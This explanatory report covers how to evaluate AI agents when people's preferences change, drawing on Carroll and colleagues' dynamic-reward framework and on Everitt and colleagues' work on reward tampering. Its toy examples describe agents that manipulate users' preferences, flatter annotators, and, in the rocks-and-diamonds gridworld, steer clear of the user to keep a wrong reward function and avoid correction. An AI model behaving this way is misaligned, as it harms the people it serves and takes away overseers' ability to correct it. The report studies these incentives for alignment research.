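# Evaluating AI Agents When Human Preferences Change

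## Judging an agent when the person's preferences change

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, and developers usually judge it by how well those actions satisfy that person's preferences. People change what they want, sometimes because of what the agent did, but the usual method treats their preferences as fixed. Anyone evaluating the agent therefore has to decide which of the person's preferences to judge it by.

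In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food. They use the case to show that the assistant cannot respect both her original wish and her current autonomy. They then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She sincerely endorses the result, but the Alice who made the first request would find it horrifying and would regard the soothing as manipulation.

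A good deal of evidence supports the example's assumption that people's evaluations change and that software can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers evidence from psychology and economics that hunger changes how impatient people are, and that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. It also cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering the information stream shifted the emotions users expressed, and a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook lowered political polarisation and raised reported well-being. These experiments show that a system's design can alter the state of mind from which people judge things, which is enough for the problem to arise.

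### Rewards, policies and learned reward models

The standard model of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function assigns each step a number representing how much a person wants it. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy for H steps (the horizon) produces a trajectory, written ξ, which is the sequence of states and actions. If R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and landing in state sₜ₊₁, the trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards over all H steps, and the best policy has the highest expected score.

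Nobody can write a reward function by hand for most of what people want from a chatbot, so developers learn one from human comparisons. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions, show people pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and record which answer each person prefers. They then fit a reward model, usually a second language model altered to output a single score, r, for each answer. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual formula, due to Bradley, Terry and Luce: the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high r, with a penalty for drifting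 from the starting model, because a model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and describes its reward models as proxies for the true objective.

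A reward model is fitted to comparisons that particular people made on particular days, so it reflects how they judged at the time. Training then optimises the agent as if those judgments were permanent.

### A model with changing reward functions

Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the set of states of the outside world.
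- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ is everything about the person at a given time that affects how they evaluate the agent's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the set of actions open to the agent.
- A joint transition rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together. Because the action aₜ appears in it, what the agent does can change the person as well as the world.
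- A family of reward functions R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), one for each θ.

Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, on the day of her first request, Alice has a view about what the assistant should do on the later day when she craves a burger, and R_θ for the earlier θ includes that view. The same step can therefore have two different scores, one for each cognitive state.

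Carroll and colleagues deliberately define a cognitive state more broadly than a set of preferences. They take a person's reward function in cognitive state θ to be whatever the best available reward-learning method would produce if developers ran it on the person in that state. Such methods pick up moods, biases and mistaken beliefs as well as settled wants. If someone doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it, a crude method would register a new reward function, even though her values have hardly changed. The formalism leaves it to the learning method to distinguish such cases from real changes in values.

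If each person has one true reward function beneath their shifting evaluations, the change is only apparent, and a better method could recover that function. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it exists, but their main reply is that developers can't yet recover it even if it does. Developers would need either a correct account of every way human feedback goes wrong or a person in ideal conditions for giving feedback, and they have neither. Until they do, they will be working with several reward functions that disagree.

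### Bob and the conspiracy content

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected sum of rewards when R_θ scores every step, whatever cognitive state the person is in at that step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the evaluator should prefer that policy. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

The main example in the paper is about as small as an example can be. Bob uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The outside world has one state, which never changes. Bob has two cognitive states, θ_natural and θ_influenced, and starts in θ_natural. Showing him the content puts him in θ_influenced for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to θ_natural, or leaves him there. His two reward functions assign these numbers:

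| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| R_natural | 10 | −100 |
| R_influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob does not want the content, even for a hypothetical future where he has become a conspiracy theorist. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he always wants it, even for later times when he might have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues invented the numbers, but chose values that a reward-learning method could plausibly return. For example, a man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists might well report that he would especially want the content kept from him if he became one.

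No policy is best under both reward functions, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Suppose the system runs for H steps and shows the content on k of them. If R_natural scores every step, the total is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k. Each showing lowers the total by 110 points, so the total is highest only at k = 0. If R_influenced scores every step, the total is −100(H − k) + 100k, or −100H + 200k. Each showing then adds 200 points, so the total is highest only at k = H. Over ten steps, never showing the content earns 100 under R_natural and −1,000 under R_influenced, while always showing it earns −1,000 and 1,000. Any k between 0 and H scores below the maximum under both functions.

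This result depends very little on the size of the numbers. If the 100 were 1 or a million, the ambiguity would remain, because the two reward functions would still rank the two actions in opposite orders. Size matters when someone adds points from R_natural to points from R_influenced, or trades one against the other. Doing so assumes that a point means the same thing to Bob in both cognitive states. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's selves make sense. A reward model fitted to pairwise choices helps little, because those choices determine only the differences between scores.

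### The evaluation standard

When a person's reward functions conflict, an evaluator needs another rule for scoring trajectories. Carroll and colleagues write this rule as U(ξ), and this report calls it the evaluation standard. A policy is optimal under U if it maximizes the expected value of U(ξ). The trajectory ξ now includes the sequence of cognitive states, so U can use the reward function Bob has at the start, at each moment, or at the end, or even one he never has.

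Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen U, any DR-MDP is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process. In the equivalent process, each state includes the full history up to that point, and every reward is zero except the last, which equals U(ξ). Existing algorithms then apply, at least in principle. The proof doesn't show which U to choose.

We could make θ part of the state and use a single reward function that depends on it, so that the reward at step t is R(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁). This function covers every case, which seems to remove the disagreement.

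Using a single reward function that takes the person's cognitive state θ as an input does not settle which preferences to judge by. When the content changes Bob from θ_natural to θ_influenced, the value of that step depends on which θ is used, and somebody has to choose. The natural reading uses θₜ, the cognitive state at the moment of action, but this assumes without argument that actions should be judged by preferences in the moment. Leaving the reading open leaves the original question unanswered. A single function also makes it harder to express what a person in one cognitive state thinks of actions taken while they are in another. A person who is not being manipulated now may object strongly to a future in which they are happily manipulated. Evaluating that future using R_θ with the earlier θ can capture this objection, which is lost if the function uses only the θ of each moment.

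Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that the mathematical structure of the problem doesn't determine the right standard. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While tired, she scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the nudges even for times when she will be tired and won't welcome them. The states, actions, transitions and numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people who side with Bob's natural self will side with Diana's energised self, which corresponds mathematically to Bob the conspiracy theorist.

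If both of those intuitions are correct, no standard that uses only the formal structure can get both cases right, because it has to treat them alike. Siding with the person as they were at the start protects Bob from the conspiracy theorists but leaves Diana on the couch, while siding with the person after the change gets Diana moving but fails to protect Bob. The intuition about Diana is the weaker of the two, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone, in which case the nudging would be paternalistic.

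The model leaves out how the preferences changed. Bob's change presumably came about through misleading material and Diana's through exercise, and a fuller description would record the difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. They answer that developers will rarely manage to elicit and encode everything relevant, and that reward learning could easily produce similar numbers for cases where people's intuitions run in opposite directions. A more basic problem is that whoever completes the description has to know which facts make a change of mind legitimate, which is a large part of what the evaluation standard was supposed to settle. A designer can choose a separate standard by hand for each of two toy cases, but a social media system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics with everything it shows, and its designer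 would need one standard that works for all of it.

### Influence and its baseline

Saying that an agent changed someone's preferences requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is how a person's reward function would have changed under that policy. Formally, it is a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states, since people's lives are uncertain even without an AI system. A policy influences the reward function if it produces a different distribution. In Bob's natural reward evolution, he stays in θ_natural throughout, and any policy that shows him the content before the final step counts as influencing him.

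An evaluation standard has an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it influences the reward function. If even one top-scoring policy leaves the natural reward evolution unchanged, the standard has no influence incentive in this sense, although an agent trained on it might still learn a policy that influences the person.

The definition is also broad in that it covers side effects. If a standard rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to alter what a user wants, the standard has an influence incentive, even though changing the user does nothing for the score. Much earlier work reserved the word "incentive" for cases where the agent gains from the change. Carroll and colleagues prefer the wider usage because accidental influence can do harm too.

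The definition also doesn't imply disapproval. A good tutor changes how a student evaluates things, and a therapy chatbot would be pointless if it never did the same for its users. The natural reward evolution may itself be a change for the worse. It is also sometimes hard to identify what counts as "doing nothing". A news recommender has to show something, so in their clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

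Four further terms are easy to confuse. Reward lock-in occurs when an agent keeps serving a person's earlier recorded preferences, or pulls the person back to them, after the person has reason to change them. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes dominant across a whole society and persists. Specification error is the gap between the reward function used to score an agent and the one that should be used, and it can exist even if nobody's preferences change. Manipulation is influence through deception, pressure or a person's weaknesses rather than through reasons the person could examine.

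### The rival standards

Developers already take a position when they pick a training method, whether or not they notice. As Kanwal and Tran summarise the analysis by Carroll and colleagues, learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had early on, RLHF favours evaluations made afterwards, and recommender systems built around engagement favour the moment. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found fault with all of them: each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings it approves of nothing but inaction. The main positions are these:

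- The preferences the person held at the start should score every step.
- Each step should answer to the preferences the person has at that moment.
- The person's final preferences should score the whole trajectory in hindsight.
- The judge should be an idealised version of the person, better informed and thinking more clearly, even if the real person could never reach that state.
- The judge should be the preferences the person would have had without the agent.
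- All the person's possible selves should judge together, so that a policy passes only if none of them rates it below inaction.
- Evaluation should look at how the preferences changed, and only permit an agent to satisfy preferences within limits on how it may alter them.

Kanwal and Tran defend a version of the last position. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want designers to govern it rather than try to eliminate it. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question the more basic assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

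## Judging by the preferences held at the start

One way to stop an agent from gaining by changing someone's mind is to fix the standard before the agent acts. Developers learn the person's reward function once and score every later step with it. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective:

U_IR(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

The formula always uses θ₀, the person's cognitive state at the start, however much the person changes. No action can alter θ₀, so the agent seems to gain nothing by making the person easier to please. For example, Alice's assistant would gain nothing by soothing her health worries, and would do best by helping her eat well, as she first asked.

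People sometimes choose this arrangement for themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas for release. Elster's 1979 essay *Ulysses and the Sirens* discusses this kind of precommitment, or self-binding (Elster 2009, *Preface and Acknowledgments*). By his definition, a person commits herself when she acts now to remove some of the options she would otherwise have later (Verbeek 2007). Elster took preferring something to mean choosing it when offered the choice, so he thought nobody could choose against their current preferences. Ulysses therefore needed the ropes, because once he preferred the Sirens he would go to them unless something outside him prevented it. Paglieri argues in *Ulysses’ will* that people use external constraints in this way all the time, and that doing so is a proper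 form of self-control, though not of willpower.

Medicine has a similar practice, the advance directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would accept or refuse if she later became unable to decide. Some psychiatric patients go further and ask staff to treat them in a future crisis even if they object at the time. If doctors may honour such requests, an assistant may presumably hold Alice to her diet. It might even do so more reliably than Alice could. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided its user cannot switch it off.

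The Ulysses analogy is a good reason to honour commitments that people have actually made, but a much weaker reason to treat every early preference as a commitment. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer, the answer is clear because the Sirens are deadly. Carroll and colleagues observe that economists who write about self-control also tend to pick cases, such as smoking, where the better course is clear. An evaluation standard has to work when the better course is unclear too. Ulysses also chose to be bound, and only on one matter for one stretch of sea. The initial-reward standard binds people on everything the reward model covers, for the whole horizon, whether or not they asked.

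### Where Bob starts

In Bob's case, the best policy depends on his preferences at the starting date. If he starts in θ_natural, R_natural scores every step, and the best policy is never to show him conspiracy content, which is the verdict most people want. If he starts in θ_influenced, R_influenced scores every step, and the best policy is always to show it.

In the second case, Bob would return to θ_natural after one step if the agent did nothing, but the agent keeps him where he is. Suppose he returns anyway, through a small random chance that the model allows. He no longer wants the content, but the agent still scores it with R_influenced, so it shows him more and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. This is reward lock-in, and it results from a standard that was meant to remove the agent's incentive to influence people.

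The agent's score does not depend on Bob's cognitive state, so the agent gains nothing from his conversion itself and would show him the content even if it did not change him. The influence is a side effect of giving him what he used to want, but it still counts as an influence incentive.

The "start" in this standard is the time when developers ran the reward learning. An earlier recommender may already have shaped Bob's θ₀, in which case judging by θ₀ preserves that recommender's influence even if Bob's preferences later change. Preferences that formed before the agent could influence them have some claim to authority, but a reward model doesn't record whether someone else had already influenced them.

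Several existing methods come close to this standard, under simplifying assumptions that Carroll and colleagues state. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations, if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person. Another would be to ask a user what she wants, fit a reward model to her answers, and train a chatbot on long simulated conversations scored by that model. Their example is Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained this way can be expected to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

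### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Researchers worried about a different problem arrived at a closely related idea. An agent's reward function is usually a computer program, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it. A standard agent maximises the rewards it will receive, whatever function produces them, so it may do well to install a more generous one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran into the problem while designing "Gödel machines", agents able to rewrite any part of their own code. They call the remedy current-reward-function optimisation. It works as follows:

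1. At time k, the agent takes the reward function it has now, Θₖ.
2. It predicts the states that each available policy would lead to.
3. It scores all of those states with Θₖ, however far ahead they lie, and adds up the scores.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest total.
5. At the next step it begins again, using whatever reward function it has by then.

A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Θₜ is the reward function in place at time t. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the function in place at the present time k. A future in which a rewritten function gives high rewards therefore scores well only if the present function also gives high rewards to the states in that future.

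The initial-reward standard differs in the last step of the list, because it never updates θ₀. But updating the reward function halfway through a task may lead the agent to spend its remaining time undoing its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent. An agent can treat the possibility of such behaviour in two ways.

An agent can plan for changes in its reward function. It starts from the final step and works out what it would do there under each reward function it might then have. It then moves back one step at a time, choosing each action in light of what its later versions would do. A later version with a different function will probably act in ways the present function scores badly, so the agent has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents generally have such a reason.

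Alternatively, the agent can ignore the possibility that its function will change. It then predicts the future as though its present function would guide all its later actions, even though the prediction will be wrong if someone changes the function. When a change comes, the agent follows the new function. Because changes to the function don't affect the predicted future, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same method in 2016 to design agents that people could interrupt safely.

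Ordinary learning algorithms may already differ in whether they plan for changes. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of actions given how the agent will actually behave, do plan for them. Q-learning, which learns the value of actions assuming the agent will act optimally afterwards, may naturally ignore changes. A developer could therefore determine this unintentionally by choosing an algorithm.

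### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each time step its reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with the wrong function, in which Θ_rock is +1 and Θ_diamond is −1. The user corrects both values when the agent passes over the user's square on the grid. Two other squares each hold one of the values, and stepping on either square flips the sign of the value it holds.

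An optimal standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything, because this yields the most reward.

An optimal agent that uses its current reward function and plans for changes leaves those two squares alone, but it also avoids the user. Under its current function, each rock in the goal area is worth 1 at every step and each diamond is worth -1. If it met the user, its later versions would replace the rocks with diamonds, which would earn a low reward under the current function. So it avoids correction and keeps gathering rocks.

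An optimal agent that ignores changes predicts that it will gather rocks whether or not it meets the user. It has nothing to gain by going around the user, so it crosses the user's square, receives the correct function and gathers diamonds as intended. However, it doesn't seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks until the user came to it.

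Everitt and colleagues say that whether an agent should ignore changes to its reward function depends on the designer's priorities. An agent that plans for changes protects its reward function from accidents, while one that ignores them lets the user revise it. They derive these behaviours for optimal agents and leave it to later work to check whether trained agents behave the same way.

### What the guarantees assume

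The general results rest on three assumptions:

- **Privacy.** The reward function does not directly affect the state of the world. It matters only through the agent's own actions.
- **No information.** The reward function tells the agent nothing about how the world will develop.
- **State-based reward.** The reward for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step, and not on which reward function is in place by then.

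If all three assumptions hold, an agent that plans for changes can have no instrumental goal concerning its reward function except to preserve it. An agent that ignores changes has no instrumental goal to influence the function, and this result requires only the assumptions of privacy and state-based reward. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions often won't hold completely. For example, if others can inspect the reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

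The assumptions suit a computer program better than a person. In a DR-MDP, a person's cognitive state changes, and people act on their cognitive states. What Alice wants affects what she buys and cooks, whatever her assistant does. Privacy fails as soon as the person's own behaviour affects the steps being scored. The agent then has an incentive to take account of what the person wants, even though the formula contains only θ₀.

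Carroll and colleagues describe an example based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which a human and a robot make soup together. The human is rewarded for the team's score and for doing the jobs she likes, and she comes to like whatever she does. At first she likes only delivering finished soups. Putting a single onion in a pot would move her tastes halfway towards onions, and she might then prefer to divide the work differently and deliver fewer soups, which would be worse under her initial reward function. A robot that optimises that function therefore has an incentive to keep her tastes as they are by blocking her way to the onions, even when letting her add one would raise the team's score with almost no downside.

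Most people would want an assistant to follow at least some of their later changes of mind. The initial-reward standard can't directly include this wish among a person's initial preferences, because the reward functions R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) don't take a later cognitive state as an input. Carroll and colleagues list the lack of explicit preferences about preference change among the limitations of their model. Adding the later state as an input would solve that problem but break the assumption of state-based reward. Once the agent earns reward for satisfying the person's later wishes, it can earn more by making those wishes easier to satisfy. The initial-reward standard resists this manipulation because it disregards later preferences, but that also locks people into their initial ones.

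### Derek the poet

Lock-in is an expected failure of a standard that looks backwards. More surprisingly, Carroll and colleagues show that the standard can also push people away from the preferences it serves. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would find that he hated the life.

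The initial reward function reflects the preferences of the ambitious Derek, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. By the time he is writing the poems, he no longer has the ambition that justified them. Losing it is a side effect of the life that the ambitious Derek scores most highly, not something the agent needed. Because the standard gives the agent no credit for preserving Derek's preferences, its score doesn't fall when it destroys them.

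A second example shows that an agent may have to change a person's preferences to satisfy the original ones. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The agent can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration, and it has to raise it to three for him to drink two. Under his original reward function, his situation improves from −1 to 0, but under his new one it scores −5, because he now worries about water and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is rather implausible.

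Once Derek is a poet, his reward function scores each step of that life at −10. The initial-reward standard never uses that number, so changing it to −10,000 would leave the best policy and its score the same. This is why Carroll and colleagues say the standard can lead to results that are arbitrarily bad as the person experiences them.

A defender of this standard can fairly reply that Derek said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and that Ulysses presumably hated being tied to the mast. If momentary misery always cancelled an earlier decision, nobody could bind themselves to anything difficult. But once the ship has passed the Sirens, Ulysses can be glad that the crew ignored him. Derek never reaches such a point, and the agent goes on encouraging him for as long as it runs. His early ambition may justify helping him try poetry, but it hardly justifies keeping him at it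 for years after he has learned what the life is like and wants to stop.

### Relearning the reward model

The natural remedy is for developers to rerun the reward learning every month, or every day, and have the agent follow the latest result. Lock-in would then seem to last only until the next update.

Carroll and colleagues examine the limiting case, in which the agent replans at every step. At time t, the agent finds the best plan for the next H steps, using the person's present reward function, R_θₜ, to score the whole plan, and takes the plan's first action. They note that this is essentially the agent described by Everitt and colleagues that ignores changes to its reward function. It also resembles what Parfit called the present-aim theory, which says that a person should act on her current aims, without giving special weight to the aims she will have later.

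Replanning helps Derek because his misery now affects what the agent does. The agent still pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious, but it stops once he is unhappy.

The remedy also depends on the agent not planning for changes. An agent that does plan for them would treat the next round of reward learning much as the gridworld agent treats the user. It would have a reason to avoid the update, or to make sure the person still gave the old answers when the update came.

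Even with an agent that ignores changes, relearning doesn't help Bob once he is a conspiracy theorist. When developers ask what he wants, he sincerely says he wants conspiracy content, so the new reward model matches R_influenced and the agent keeps showing it to him. Asking more often doesn't help, because he would give the same answer. Relearning can correct an influence that leaves people dissatisfied, as Derek's does, but not one that they come to endorse, as they would if a manipulator succeeded.

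Relearning preserves whatever preferences Bob has when the developers ask, which can make matters worse. Suppose he starts in θ_natural and something other than the agent, such as a persuasive friend, briefly puts him in θ_influenced. An agent that still used his initial reward function would show him nothing, and he would return to θ_natural a step later. An agent that relearned his preferences while he was in θ_influenced would start showing him conspiracy content and keep him there. If Bob instead started as a conspiracy theorist and stopped being one by chance, relearning at that point would keep him from becoming one again, while an agent using his initial reward function would draw him back.

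## Judging by preferences in the moment or in hindsight

An agent that relearns Bob's preferences every day still lets today's Bob judge everything that will happen to him later. The alternative is to let the Bob who lives through each step judge that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment is appealing because the self living through it is the one affected, so no earlier or later self should overrule them. This approach handles Derek's case well. He would hate every step of a poet's life, so an agent that counts his misery at each step never pushes him into it.

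A developer could also wait until the end and ask the person to look back. The final-reward objective scores every step with θ_H, the cognitive state the person is in after the last one:

U_FR(ξ) = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

A person judging in hindsight knows how things turned out and has usually thought harder about what they want. We trust hindsight when we ask graduates, rather than new students, whether a degree was worth the trouble.

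Unlike initial reward, both formulas let the agent affect which reward function scores it, because θₜ and θ_H depend partly on its own actions.

### When converting Bob starts to pay

Suppose Bob starts in θ_natural. Under real-time reward, the first showing of conspiracy content scores −100, because natural Bob judges it. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at 100. Always showing the content therefore earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing it earns 10H. Under final reward, a single Bob judges all the steps, so always showing the content earns 100H. The totals are:

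| Steps (H) | Real-time, never show | Real-time, always show | Final, never show | Final, always show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Real-time reward favors conversion when there are at least three steps. Conversion scores 110 points less at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and 90 points more at every step after that. Final reward favors conversion even when there is only one step, because it doesn't count natural Bob's objection. Carroll and colleagues therefore expect final reward to permit even more influence than real-time reward. Diana's case has the same numbers, so both standards also favor having her trainer nudge her, which many people would welcome.

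Final reward also goes wrong with Derek, because the agent can time the change in his preferences so that he approves at the end. The best policy keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He gives up poetry, recovers his old ambition and looks back with approval on a period he hated at the time.

Lowering natural Bob's score for the first showing only lengthens the horizon at which real-time reward favors converting him. A defender of real-time reward might argue that he should score it far below −100 if he really can't bear the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist. But even with a score of −10,000, conversion gives a higher total reward from 113 steps onwards. To prevent it at every horizon, Bob would have to make his objection grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may adjust his scores to get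 the outcome he wants, so may the conspiracy theorist, and neither has a reason to stop adjusting them.

The defender can also accept that, if the scores are accurate and comparable, the agent should give Bob the life of a conspiracy theorist, because that life contains more of what he wants at the time. This position is consistent, but it relies on two disputed assumptions, that the scores are comparable and that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments.

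### Overruling a unanimous person

The need for points to be comparable across a person's selves causes problems even when those selves agree. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who, in her ordinary state, gives the agent 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. Being influenced puts her in an altered state, where she gives it 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. If the agent does nothing, she returns to her ordinary state. She prefers that the agent do nothing in both states, so the case has no normative ambiguity.

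Real-time reward nevertheless favours influencing her at every step except the last. Over ten steps, this earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, compared with 50 for leaving her alone throughout. Final reward favours leaving her alone for nine steps and influencing her at the tenth, so that her altered self evaluates all ten steps. This earns 9 × 25 + 20 = 245, again compared with 50.

Her two reward functions differ only by a constant, 20, which a reward model fitted to pairwise choices can't detect. An agent using such a model could change what a person is like because of a constant that the data don't determine. Engagement data do have a fixed scale, since a click counts the same in any cognitive state, but someone who clicks more isn't necessarily better off.

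Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect her autonomy when all her selves agree, and that seems right. One could still argue that 20 points in the altered state are worth having, whatever she says about the means. But if comparing her selves' scores can justify overruling all of them, the scores no longer represent what she wants.

### Recommenders and human feedback

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward. Their developers count engagement, such as a click, as the reward at each step, and the user gives it in whatever state of mind she is in at the time. Because the system maximises the total, it can exploit regularities in how she changes. A chatbot would have much the same objective if its developers trained it to maximise the sum of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given after each turn of a conversation.

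The match depends on three simplifying assumptions. The system's record of a user must be rich enough to reveal her cognitive state, which is fairly plausible for a platform that stores years of her behaviour. People in the same cognitive state must respond and change in the same way, so that the system can learn about one user from another. The training data must cover the kinds of people and situations the system will encounter once deployed.

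RLHF looks more like final reward, because annotators usually read a finished answer before they judge it. To make the comparison exact, Carroll and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step and suppose that the annotator's view shifts a little as she reads. She then judges the whole answer by the view she holds after reading it. They must also assume that she returns to the same starting view before each new answer, and they admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. The comparison is more natural when a user rates an entire conversation at the end.

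In ordinary RLHF, the person judging the model's responses is often a paid annotator rather than the eventual user. This gives the model an incentive to win over the annotator, through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward facts if those work. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether trained models do this.

Without the simplifications, a learned reward function blends the judgments of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect this blend to also create incentives for the agent to influence people's preferences, because nobody designed it to correctly weigh a person's preferences at one time against their preferences at another.

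### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that the pattern in Bob's case holds for a class of problems they call 2-reward DR-MDPs. In these problems, the person has two possible cognitive states, θ_before and θ_after, and starts in θ_before. Every action has a deterministic result. The person moves to θ_after only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state, and the person can never move back.

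For a policy π that starts from state s and cognitive state θ, let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim U_RT(ξ₀:ₕ) / h, as the number of steps h grows without limit

Write s′ for the state that follows the influence action. Theorem 1 then says that if some policy π and some ε > 0 satisfy

r̄(π, s′, θ_after) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_before) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that never influence the person, real-time reward has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if life after the influence can score better on average than any life without it, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal.

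The proof builds a policy that goes to the state where influence is possible, takes the influence action, and follows π from then on:

1. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, k. However badly those steps score, their total is a fixed amount, and dividing it by an ever larger h makes it vanish. The constructed policy therefore has the same long-run average as π.
2. Its average exceeds that of any policy without influence by more than ε, so after enough steps its total leads by more than εh.
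3. A finite problem has finitely many such rivals to beat. Each falls behind at some horizon, and beyond the longest of those horizons they all have.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the agent stops, but the same arithmetic applies. His averages are 100 and 10, so the higher average eventually outweighs any one-time loss from converting him.

The theorem covers welcome influence, such as good tutoring, as well as harmful influence. It doesn't give a particular horizon, which could be longer than any that developers use. But it shows that a person's initial objection, however strong, won't protect her under real-time reward if the agent plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* example shows how this incentive can arise in an ordinary task. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions collects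 up to two more points per soup than one who enjoys delivering plates. A robot that maximises the real-time reward of a player who prefers plates therefore has reason to block the plates until she gives in and learns to like onions.

### Three effects of the horizon

An obvious response is to keep the horizon short. Researchers have disagreed about whether this helps, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

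A short horizon limits what the agent can learn to do. If it takes twenty conversations to shift someone's politics, an agent trained on single conversations can't try that strategy during training, so it can't discover that it works. A longer horizon makes it possible to learn slower strategies like this one, in addition to those the agent could already learn.

The horizon also determines whether influence gains more reward than it loses. The agent can convert Bob in one step, but under real-time reward it has no reason to unless it plans at least three steps ahead.

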